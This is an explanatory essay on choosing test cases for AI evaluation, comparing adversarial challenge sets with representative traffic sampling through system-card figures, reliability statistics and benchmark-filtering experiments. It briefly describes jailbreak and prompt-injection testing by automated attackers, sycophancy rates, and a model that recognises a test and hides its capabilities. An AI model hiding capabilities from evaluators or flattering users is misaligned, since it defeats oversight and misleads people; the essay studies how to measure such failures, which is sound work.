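# Adversarial and Representative Evaluation of AI Systems

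## Two ways to choose test cases and what each measures

Adversarial and representative evaluations of an AI system differ in how the evaluator picks the test cases. In an adversarial test, the evaluator searches for or selects cases that the system is likely to fail. In a representative test, the evaluator samples cases to match a stated population of tasks or user requests. OpenAI uses both kinds of test on its language models and publishes the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. The two kinds can produce very different results for the same model and the same type of failure.

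OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports two measurements of harassment. On a set of difficult conversations, GPT-5.5 scored 0.822, which means that 17.8% of its responses broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI also took recent conversations between users and the previous model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and labeled the results with an automatic grader. From these it estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies, or roughly one in 1,800, would count as potential harassment. The 17.8% rate on the difficult conversations is about 320 times as high.

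Both figures can be right because they describe different populations. OpenAI built the difficult set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic" (live use by customers). The estimate of 0.056% covers the whole mix of things people ask ChatGPT, most of which give a model little occasion to harass anyone. The first figure is also a share of responses to a hand-picked set of conversations, while the traffic estimate is a share of all turns, so longer conversations count for more in it. Both figures measure the model by itself, and OpenAI expects users to meet fewer violations than the traffic estimate implies because there are other safeguards around the model.

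The smaller figure is also less reliable. OpenAI calls the procedure behind it experimental and says its estimates sometimes have significant biases. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put the harassment rate of the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 8.6 per 100,000 turns, or 0.0086%. This sixfold drop almost certainly doesn't reflect an improvement, because OpenAI had changed its procedure so much that it declared the old estimates not comparable, and it found no significant change in harassment when it ran both models through the new procedure. Even if the true rate for GPT-5.5 were ten times the published estimate, the results of the two tests would still differ by a factor of more than thirty.

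### Cases, graders and rates

A test case is an input together with whatever the grader needs to judge the output. For a chatbot, the input is usually a conversation up to and including a user's message. The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. OpenAI mostly uses language models as graders, and they make mistakes. For example, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 lost points in the hate category over requests to translate hateful text, even though company policy allows such translations.

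Grading mistakes distort results much more when failures are rare. Suppose a grader wrongly flags one harmless turn in 2,000. A model that never harassed anybody would show a harassment rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic, almost as high as the published estimate. On the difficult set, the same flaw would shift the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its labels may lack precision for rare behaviours.

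The failure rate is the share of cases from a stated distribution on which the system fails, and it is hard to interpret unless a case is defined. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it makes more claims per response.

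The target distribution is the population of inputs about which the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion, for example next month's traffic. Write *D*(*x*) for the probability that input *x* turns up in that population, and *p*(*x*) for the probability that the system fails when it gets *x*. The failure rate is then an average of *p* weighted by *D*:

*R*(*D*) = Σ *D*(*x*) · *p*(*x*), summed over all inputs *x*.

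The model determines *p*. The evaluator, or the world, determines *D*. Anyone who changes *D* changes *R* without touching the model.

In a hypothetical example, one request in 400 is provocative and the rest are ordinary, and a model fails on 18% of the provocative requests and 0.01% of the ordinary ones. A challenge set, which is a fixed collection of cases that earlier models failed or that were hard for them, would contain only the provocative requests.

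| Situation | Failure rate on the challenge set | Failure rate on traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18% | 0.055% |
| Same model, provocative requests become twice as common | 18% | 0.10% |
| New model fails half as often on provocative requests | 9% | 0.032% |
| New model fails ten times as often on ordinary requests | 18% | 0.14% |

In the second row, users encounter nearly twice as many failures even though the model has not changed. In the last row, the model has become much worse for its users, but the challenge set does not detect this.

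In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) set out conditions under which a test score can be used to estimate a rate of this kind. They distinguish the empirical error, the average error over the cases in a test set, from the expected error, the average over the distribution that the cases came from. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, the empirical error is the observed share of failures and the expected error is *R*(*D*). Inferring the expected error from the empirical error is justified if the test data are independent of the models under test, the cases are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough cases. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, though usually with wider error margins.

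OpenAI's difficult harassment set does not measure how often models fail in average traffic. OpenAI chose the cases by looking at where its own models went wrong, so the data depend on those models, and it did not sample the cases from average traffic. Adding more cases of the same sort would only give a more precise failure rate for difficult conversations, a category that was defined for testing and does not resemble any user's normal use.

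*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. Margins of error are larger for generalized accuracy because the test questions are themselves a sample, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. But "similar" here means similar to the questions in the test. Results from a challenge set therefore generalize only to similar challenge cases, and a claim about users requires a sample of what users do.

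### Three things called adversarial

People use "adversarial" to describe a way of finding test cases, a set of cases already found, or a way of combining results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes all three in its chapter on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it has been trained to refuse.

In a live search, an attacker works directly against the model being tested. For example, OpenAI's automated attackers probe Astra, read its answers and change their approach over several turns. The result depends on the attacker as much as on the model, so a stronger attacker, or the same one with a larger budget, will get a different score from the same model. The score therefore needs to be reported with a threat model, which describes who the attacker is and their access, effort and aim.

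A challenge set stays fixed while the models change. For its static jailbreak test, OpenAI collected prompts from attacker models instructed to break past GPT models. Astra refused at high rates, and the older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often. OpenAI notes that this was expected because the attackers had aimed the prompts at earlier models, so the size of the gap partly reflects how the company collected them. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, to guard against the possibility that Astra had merely learned one attacker's patterns. A challenge set doesn't need an attacker, because the rule for selecting cases is what makes it adversarial. The conversations that users flagged for factual errors, for example, came from people who presumably mostly just wanted an answer.

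In OpenAI's multiturn test, which uses a worst-case score, the attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. An average score instead measures the share of attempts the model resists. If each attempt succeeded with probability 1%, independently of the others, the average defence rate would be 99% for any *n*, but the chance of resisting all *n* attempts would be 0.99 to the power *n*, or about 90% for ten attempts and 37% for a hundred. Real attempts are not independent, so the worst-case score will fall at a different rate, but the two scores will still diverge as long as some attempts succeed and others fail. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 reports a worst-case score for jailbreaks and an average success rate for attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, on prompt injection (malicious instructions that try to override those the model should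 obey). Worst-case scores are also noisy. With a large budget, as OpenAI notes, the grader as well as the model has to be reliable on every attempt, and one mistaken label is enough to turn a pass into a failure.

### Two things called representative

"Representative" most often means that the cases match what users ask. The 0.056% estimate is meant to reflect this. It comes from deployment simulation, which regenerates replies in past conversations to forecast how a new model will behave. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI drew a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations, after excluding users who do not let the company use their data to improve models and conversations that involve more than text. The resulting rates describe only the remaining conversations, so the population still needs to be stated.

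Drawing test cases from real use does not make a set representative, and OpenAI's wording has blurred this. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which introduced OpenAI's difficult set as Production Benchmarks, described the conversations as representative of production data and, a few lines later, as specifically designed to be more challenging. By the GPT-5.5 card, the wording was "representative of challenging examples from production data", which is accurate but easy to misread. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, more bluntly describes the same evaluations as production data, "albeit adversarially selected".

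The other meaning concerns difficulty for people. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system can do an accountant's job might collect tasks with the same spread of difficulty as the profession, from routine entries to problems that take a specialist all day. Such a set can match the job's difficulty without reflecting how often each task comes up or which tasks accountants would give to an AI system. The tasks that are hard for people also may not be the ones that are hard for the system. NIST's statisticians used the answers of 22 language models to estimate the difficulty of each question in GPQA-Diamond, a set of demanding questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Difficulty for the models was only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. NIST suggests that people and models may struggle with different questions, or that the labels may be a poor guide even to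 human difficulty. In either case, an evaluator would have trouble using such labels to predict where a model will fail.

This is also why difficulty alone makes a test neither adversarial nor representative. The classification depends on how the cases were chosen. A physicist who writes hard questions without looking at any model's mistakes has neither selected for failure nor sampled a population of users. Scores don't reveal how cases were chosen either. OpenAI selected the Production Benchmarks cases for nonviolent illicit behaviour for their difficulty, yet GPT-5.4 scored a perfect 1.000 on them and GPT-5.5 scored 0.993. A faithful sample of a very demanding job could produce a failure rate of 60% without any adversarial selection.

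### Can it fail, and how often?

Adversarial tests are the right tool for finding out whether and how a system can fail. One verified failure proves that it can, and engineers can study the transcript. Random sampling works poorly for this when failures are rare. If 0.056% of turns contain a failure, an evaluator who draws 1,000 turns has a 57% chance of seeing none. Estimating how often the system fails in use requires a representative test, because hand-picked failures don't show their frequency. Williams and colleagues describe both goals, stress-testing a model in situations that almost never arise and learning how often it misbehaves in deployment. They say the usual pre-release tests across the industry consist of prompts that developers chose for being difficult, severe or adversarial. Such prompts are much better suited to stress-testing than to measuring how often failures occur.

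Finding no failures also means different things under the two methods. If an adversarial search finds none, the result shows only that a particular attacker with a particular budget didn't find any. If a large random sample contains none, the failure rate in the sampled population is probably low, but this is little evidence that the system will withstand a determined person who types things ordinary users don't.

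Which question matters more depends on the harm. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi writes that he doesn't much mind if someone can trick a model into hateful statements, as long as hateful output is rare in practice. For most disallowed content, he cares more about typical performance than about adversarial prompts. That seems right for harms that add up across millions of conversations. It would be a poor rule for help with a biological weapon, where even one success may be unacceptable despite a low average rate.

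The two designs sometimes agree. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both kinds of test for sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. On a fixed set of messages that could provoke it, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the new main model, a drop of 64%. In a random sample of live responses, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Here the provocative set gave a fair idea of the relative change in live use.

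Absolute rates from challenging tests are harder to translate into rates for typical use. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI judged the prompts in its gender bias test to be about ten times as challenging as normal traffic, so it divided the model's score by ten to estimate bias in typical use. Dividing GPT-5.5's harassment result by ten would give 1.8%, about thirty times the estimate from real conversations.

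## What theory says about finding faults and estimating reliability

In the 1980s and 1990s, software engineers argued over a similar choice. Most companies tested programs by looking for bugs, while a minority ran them as customers would and waited for failures. One development method, Cleanroom, largely gave up looking for bugs, which alarmed experienced developers of software such as flight control. Neither side had good evidence, because testing the same product twice by different methods costs too much.

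Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues turned the argument into a probability problem in *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability* (1997) and extended the analysis in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (1998). They call testing that looks for failures "debug testing" and testing that imitates real use "operational testing". Operational testing is representative testing, because testers draw inputs from the target distribution, which engineers call the operational profile. Debug testing is slightly broader than adversarial testing because it also includes methods that try to exercise every part of a program.

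### Reliability after repair

Earlier theorists mostly compared testing methods by the chance that a set of tests would find at least one failure. On that measure, a failure that customers never encounter counts as much as one they encounter daily. Frankl and colleagues instead compared methods by delivered reliability, which depends on how often the program still fails in real use after developers fix everything the tests found.

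In their model, a failure region is a set of inputs that make the program fail and that a single change would fix. They prefer this term to "fault" because programmers can repair the same failure in many ways, so often no single piece of code is the faulty one. Each region *i* has a failure rate *qᵢ*, the probability that an input from real use lands in it, and a detection rate *dᵢ*, the probability that one debug test lands in it. When a test lands in a region, the developers' repair removes the whole region.

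A region survives *T* debug tests with probability (1 − *dᵢ*)ᵀ. It survives *T* operational tests with probability (1 − *qᵢ*)ᵀ, because operational tests hit it exactly as often as users do. The expected failure rate after repair is therefore:

- after debug testing, Σ *qᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*)ᵀ
- after operational testing, Σ *qᵢ*(1 − *qᵢ*)ᵀ

If there is only one region, debug testing is better whenever *d* is larger than *q*. If a debug test costs ten times as much as an operational one, it has to be about ten times as likely to hit the region to be worth it. If there are several regions, debug testing is certain to be better when its detection rate is higher than the failure rate in every region. Frankl and colleagues suspect that most people who test to find bugs tacitly believe this about their own tests, and they call it a very strong assumption.

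### A program with two faults

Suppose that fault A strikes 1% of uses and fault B strikes 0.01%, so the program fails in 1.01% of uses. ("Fault" is shorthand for a failure region here.) The debug testers have a knack for finding B. Each of their tests hits B with probability 0.1, but A with probability only 0.001. After 100 tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure rates are:

- operational: 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.0001 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00366 + 0.00010, or 0.38%
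- debug: 0.01 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.0001 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00905 + 0.000000003, or 0.90%

The debug team is almost certain to find a failure, while the operational team has a 36% chance of finding none. The debug team therefore does better by the older measure. But after testing, its program fails more than twice as often as the operational team's, because the debug team has fixed the fault that users rarely encounter and probably missed the one that causes a failure in one use out of a hundred.

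The order depends on how long the teams keep going.

| Tests run by each team | Expected failure rate, operational | Expected failure rate, debug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| 100 | 0.38% | 0.90% |
| 1,000 | 0.009% | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.0037% | 0.00005% |

The debug team pulls ahead after about 5,100 tests. By then the operational team has almost certainly repaired A and is waiting for B, which turns up once in 10,000 tests.

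Which method is better also depends on how much harm each fault does. Frankl and colleagues count every failure equally, though they note in a footnote that real failures can differ greatly in their consequences. Suppose a failure from A does one unit of harm and a failure from B does 1,000. The untested program then does 110 units of harm per 1,000 uses. After 100 operational tests it still does about 103, and after 100 debug tests only about 9. In this example, the two methods reduce harm equally when B is about 54 times as harmful as A, so an evaluator needs a rough estimate of how harmful each failure is to know which method is better.

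### When each method wins

Frankl and colleagues call the worst case for debug testing the "debugger's nightmare". The program has many failure regions, and testers keep finding and fixing them, but users notice no difference because nearly all the regions are tiny. Real software seems to have a similar problem. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years. In Zhao's illustration, removing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Zhao considers benchmarks built from difficult tasks closer to debug testing than to reliability testing.

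Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) had already raised the same worry about neural networks in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. They said researchers were spending their effort on adversarial examples (inputs that make a network err) without asking whether anyone would encounter them. They proposed searching for adversarial examples that are relatively likely to occur in use.

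This fits a result from Frankl and colleagues on how a debug tester should divide effort among failures. Suppose the tester has a fixed chance per test of hitting some failure region and can divide that chance freely among the regions. With only one test, the tester should put all of it on the region that users hit most often. With more tests, it is better to spread the chance across regions, but if failures are equally severe, a rarer one should never get a larger share than a more common one. The debug team in the example above gave the larger share to rarer failures.

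Debug testing does well when the testers know where the frequent failures are. In one example from the 1998 paper, a program has one failure region that users hit once in 1,000 uses and nineteen that they hit once in 10,000 uses each. The debug testers are good at finding the first region but rarely find the others. After 400 tests, debug testing leaves an expected failure rate of 0.226%, against 0.250% for operational testing. Operational testing catches up at about 1,318 tests, and after 10,000 it has cut the rate to 0.07%, against 0.19% for debug testing. Frankl and colleagues admit that they had to adjust the numbers carefully to give debug testing even this small advantage, since in this example it has the lower chance of finding a failure.

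A stronger case for debug testing is that operational tests will almost never hit a failure that occurs once in a hundred million uses, so deliberate search is the only hope of removing it. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, a 2019 paper on testing neural networks, gives two further reasons why engineers hunt for bugs. They believe a program should be correct in every context, and they often lack a precise operational profile. Neither reason makes the search efficient, but operational testing can be impossible without a profile.

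All of these comparisons use averages, which hide the risk of missing a reliability target. In another example, a program has one large fault that causes failures in 1% of uses and five small ones that each cause failures in 0.1%. The developer wants a failure rate of 1% or less, and each method gets six tests. A debug tester who makes one attempt at each fault, with a 50% chance of finding each small one and a 1% chance of finding the large one, is 97% sure to find something. The operational tester has only a 9% chance of finding anything but is slightly more likely to meet the target, at 5.8% against 4.1%. Meeting the target requires finding either the large fault or all five small ones, and the operational tester has six chances to find the large fault instead of one.

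Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, extended this analysis by letting the faults differ from program to program. In their main example, debug testing and operational testing produce the same average failure rate after 16,384 tests, but about 10% of the debug-tested programs still contain at least one large fault, while practically none of the operationally tested programs do. After twice as many tests, debug testing has an average failure rate about a seventh as high, yet 1.2% of its programs are still worse than the average program was before any testing. A company that ships only one model might reasonably prefer operational testing, despite its worse average, to avoid the small chance of shipping a very unreliable model.

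The numbers in all these examples are invented. They show which quantities matter, but an AI developer can't use them to learn what its own system's failure regions look like.

### Repairing a trained model

The model depends on Frankl and colleagues' definition of a fix as a change that removes the failures in question and introduces no new ones. They knew this was optimistic even for ordinary programs, where a programmer can read the code and work out what else a change affects. Developers of language models usually repair behaviour by further training, which adjusts numbers that the language model also uses for many other tasks.

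Even narrowly targeted repairs can have side effects. *RESCUE* (2026) describes a method that locates the small part of a network involved in one pattern of errors, retrains it, and then moves on to the next pattern. After five such repairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 73% to 76% on one set of maths problems but fell from 48% to 42% on another. A second model, Qwen3-8B, kept its maths scores, and its average on a group of other benchmarks barely changed, although it gained two points on two of them and lost three and four points on two others. Some of these changes may be noise, but they fit poorly with a theory in which the set of failures can only shrink. *Beyond Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with general updates, which can make a model worse at tasks it used to handle reliably even as its overall benchmark scores improve.

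A repair's side effects matter most when the fault is rare. In the two-fault example, repairing B prevents a failure in 0.01% of uses. If the retraining breaks one ordinary request in 5,000, it adds failures in 0.02% of uses, and the program becomes less reliable. The same side effect would be small compared with the benefit of repairing A. A developer might still accept the side effect to remove B if B were dangerous enough.

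A repair can also be too narrow. Frankl and colleagues point out that how a tester found a failure can mislead the programmer into fixing only part of the failure region. A language model trained on a batch of successful jailbreaks could likewise learn to refuse those wordings and little else. OpenAI kept one attacker out of Astra's training to guard against this.

The theory also assumes that a program always gives the same answer to the same input, whereas language models usually generate text partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of responses even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove this randomness, and warns that one to three responses per prompt are not enough to rule failures out. For a language model, a failure region is therefore a set of inputs with a raised chance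 of failure. A test on an input in that region can still pass, so a developer who reruns a prompt once after a repair learns little about whether it worked.

Each repair also changes the system that earlier tests measured, and Zhao notes that a change in the software or its configuration can invalidate a claim about reliability. To estimate the repaired model's failure rate, the developer needs a fresh sample rather than the cases that guided the repair, because the model is no longer independent of those cases.

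### What a clean result proves

Suppose the fresh sample contains no failures. If the system fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent trials, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, the chance is 0.5% for a system that fails 1% of the time and 59% for one that fails 0.1% of the time. Seeing no failures is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a 0.1% rate.

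To turn this into a bound, the evaluator looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 trials the exact bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The 95% confidence describes the test procedure, because if the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one such test in twenty would find no failures. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.57%, which would also depend on what the evaluator had reason to believe beforehand.

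*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use the same rule when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Thoroughness matters just as much when testing a chatbot. If the grader catches only half of all failures, finding none in 520 trials puts the upper bound on the true failure rate at about 1.15% instead of 0.57%.

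A system at the upper bound of 0.57% would fail about 5,700 times in a million uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates expected failures this way, multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries, and reports that models with comparable benchmark scores can differ substantially on this count. Bounding the rate at 0.056%, OpenAI's estimate for harassment by GPT-5.5, would take about 5,350 trials without a failure, and bounding it at one in a million would take three million. This is why Frankl and colleagues say that debug testing might make a program extremely reliable but can't demonstrate that it has. Only operational testing could do that, and it would need an infeasible number of tests.

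### A clean result against a single failure

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to work out how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, something a bound doesn't provide. The paper is a July preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary and claims credit only for the consequences drawn from it.

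Take two hypotheses about a model. On one it fails at rate *p*, and on the other it is safer and fails half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one:

[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

For 520 trials and *p* = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, so someone who began with even odds would raise the probability of the safer hypothesis only from 50% to 56%. With *p* = 1%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability would rise to 93%.

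A single failure also has a likelihood ratio. A failure on any given trial is twice as probable under the riskier hypothesis, but the other 519 trials had no failures and are still evidence for the safer hypothesis. The table converts Kaur's figures into odds.

| Failure rate under the riskier hypothesis | No failure in 520 trials | One failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer hypothesis | 6.8 to 1 for the safer hypothesis |
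| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the safer hypothesis | 1.8 to 1 for the safer hypothesis |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer hypothesis | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier hypothesis |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer hypothesis | 1.95 to 1 for the riskier hypothesis |

A single failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when *p* is about 0.69/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 trials. The failure is stronger evidence only when *p* is lower than that. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who regard safety benchmarks as nearly worthless.

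The argument is narrower than it sounds, because a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when the riskier hypothesis puts the failure rate between 0.13% and 0.27%. Above about 0.27%, as Kaur acknowledges, one failure in 520 trials also favours the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model would probably have failed more often. At a rate of 1%, for example, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure only in the sense that it favours the safer hypothesis more.

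These odds also apply only to which failure rate is right, not to whether the model can fail at all. One reproduced failure is still close to proof that it can, unless the procedure often raises false alarms. If the failure is rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that the model can't fail.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should want odds of 100 to 1 that the model is safe before approving it. If the riskier rate is 1%, 915 trials without a failure are enough. At 0.1% it takes 9,204 trials, and at 0.01% it takes 92,097. Reliably detecting a difference between two models generally takes more cases than bounding the failure rate of one.

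### Attacks that work on everything

The same reasoning applies when a person or program attacks the model adaptively, and here it is more favourable to adversarial testing. Suppose a campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptably safe ones. If the campaign fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptably safe are multiplied by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A fixed set of prompts with a failure rate of 0.1% under the riskier hypothesis would need about 4,400 clean trials to shift the odds by the same amount. A skilled attacker can therefore provide evidence far more efficiently than a large benchmark.

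If the campaign also succeeds against 90% of safe models, however, either result is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. If it succeeds against 85% of safe models, five failed campaigns in a row shift the odds by a factor of only 7.6, less than one failure of a campaign that discriminates well between the hypotheses. For this reason Kaur regards the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the forbidden output, as a poor measure of how much an evaluation proves. It measures how often the attack works on the model being tested, but not how often it would work on an acceptable one.

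An attack that breaks every model gives no reason to trust one model more than another, but it can still be important. If it extracts usable instructions for a weapon, then every model can give them, and the evaluator's idea of an acceptable model may have been wrong.

To judge how much evidence a failed campaign provides, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. The attackers try their method on it and record how often they succeed. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate. The corresponding rate for acceptable models is harder to get, since someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. If the new model recognises the test and hides what it can do, the success rate on the control will overstate how well the attack detects the capability in the new model.

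### Counting independent trials

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but in safety tests they often aren't. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, adjusting each one to the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different attacker or random seed. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework by counting each message as a separate trial.

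Fixed prompts can depend on each other too, because benchmarks often include many versions of the same request. If 520 prompts consisted of 52 requests in ten wordings each, and a model always treated all ten alike, the evaluator would effectively have only 52 trials. With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.6% instead of 0.57%. Real prompts rarely overlap this much. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per cluster and *ρ* is the correlation within clusters. With 25 prompts per cluster and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, which puts the bound near 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends reporting a statistical model of the clusters alongside the simple bound.

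Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, lets readers calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that in four cases the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users would care about the rate per response, because they receive responses, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%.

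Kaur points out that even if the trials are independent, a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless the evaluator assumes some connection between the test prompts and real use, since all the failures could lie among inputs that the test almost never includes. The evaluator might assume that ordinary requests are easier than the test prompts, or reweight the cases to match real use, but either step needs its own support. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries.

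That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be much closer to what real attackers type. Researchers outside the AI companies often lack data even on ordinary use. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) sets out a method for estimating reliability from an operational profile, but had to simulate the profile by weighting four public benchmarks by size. Data on attacks is even scarcer, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic.

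## Experiments on benchmarks built from questions that models fail

Around 2018, researchers began to build capability tests, called challenge sets, from questions that some existing model got wrong. The two main methods are to delete the questions that are easy for a model from an existing test, or to pay people to write new questions until a model fails. In both cases, the adversary is the model whose mistakes determine which questions stay in the set.

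Most of the experiments use a task called natural language inference. The system reads a passage and a statement, then decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it, or does neither. Guessing gets about a third of the answers right.

### Deleting the easy questions

The best-known filtering method is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later tested it on several well-known benchmarks. It works as follows:

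1. Train a language model on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to turn every other question into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. Split the remaining questions at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and have it predict the answers to the other part.
3. Give each question a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
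4. Delete the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they are above a threshold.
5. Repeat until few questions pass the threshold or the set reaches a minimum size.

AFLite deletes a question if a simple classifier can learn the answer from patterns in the other questions. Some of these patterns are shortcuts that have little to do with the task. In SNLI, a large set of inference questions written by crowd workers, the model RoBERTa got 72% right when it was given only the statement, without the passage. After filtering, RoBERTa got 48.5% right from the statement alone.

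RoBERTa's accuracy with the passage included fell from 92.6% on the original SNLI to 62.6% on the filtered version. The smaller training set left after filtering explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random sample of the same size. Human accuracy fell much less, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues conclude that the original scores overstated what the models could do.

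The comparison favors people, because AFLite removed questions that were easy for a model. If the researchers had removed questions people found easy, human accuracy would have fallen further. Le Bras and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter may delete questions that are easy for legitimate reasons. Their better evidence comes from HANS, a separate test designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a passage implies any statement that repeats part of it word for word. On questions where this gives the wrong answer, RoBERTa scored 28% after training on all of SNLI and 46% after training on the third that remained after filtering. On several other tests, filtering the training data made little difference.

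### Writing questions until the model fails

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a target answer, such as "contradiction", and asked them to write a statement that fitted the answer but that the model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's prediction immediately and kept trying until the model got one wrong or they reached the limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds.

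One passage explained that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. The worker wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model answered that the passage implied this. Two other people then checked whether the correct answer was "contradiction". When they disagreed, as they did here, a third person broke the tie. Only confirmed model failures could enter the test set.

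After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger adversary on the new data and started again with new passages.

| Round | Adversary | Submissions the model appeared to get wrong | Submissions that checkers confirmed it got wrong | Average time per confirmed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa models | 16.6% | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa models | 17.5% | 8.6% | 284 seconds |

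The third round also used news, fiction and other new kinds of passage, which may be why the error rate rose slightly. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate of confirmed errors fell to 6.9%.

The models used as adversaries scored very poorly on the test sets. BERT scored 91.3% on SNLI but zero on the first round's test set, which contained only questions that BERT had failed. In later rounds, a different RoBERTa model could answer each attempt, so a score of zero was no longer guaranteed, but these models still scored only about 20%, well below chance.

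In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a web platform and extended it to question answering, sentiment and hate speech. For sentiment, they found that workers wrote more varied examples when they edited a sentence from a real review than when they wrote from scratch. For hate speech, they hired and trained analysts, who often wrote pairs of nearly identical texts, one hateful and one not, to find the model's boundary between the two.

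### The case for using model failures

Supporters of building benchmarks from questions that models fail want tests that leave room for improvement. GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, became too easy for models within about a year. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) justifies its new set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions by pointing out that the best models already scored above 90% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge.

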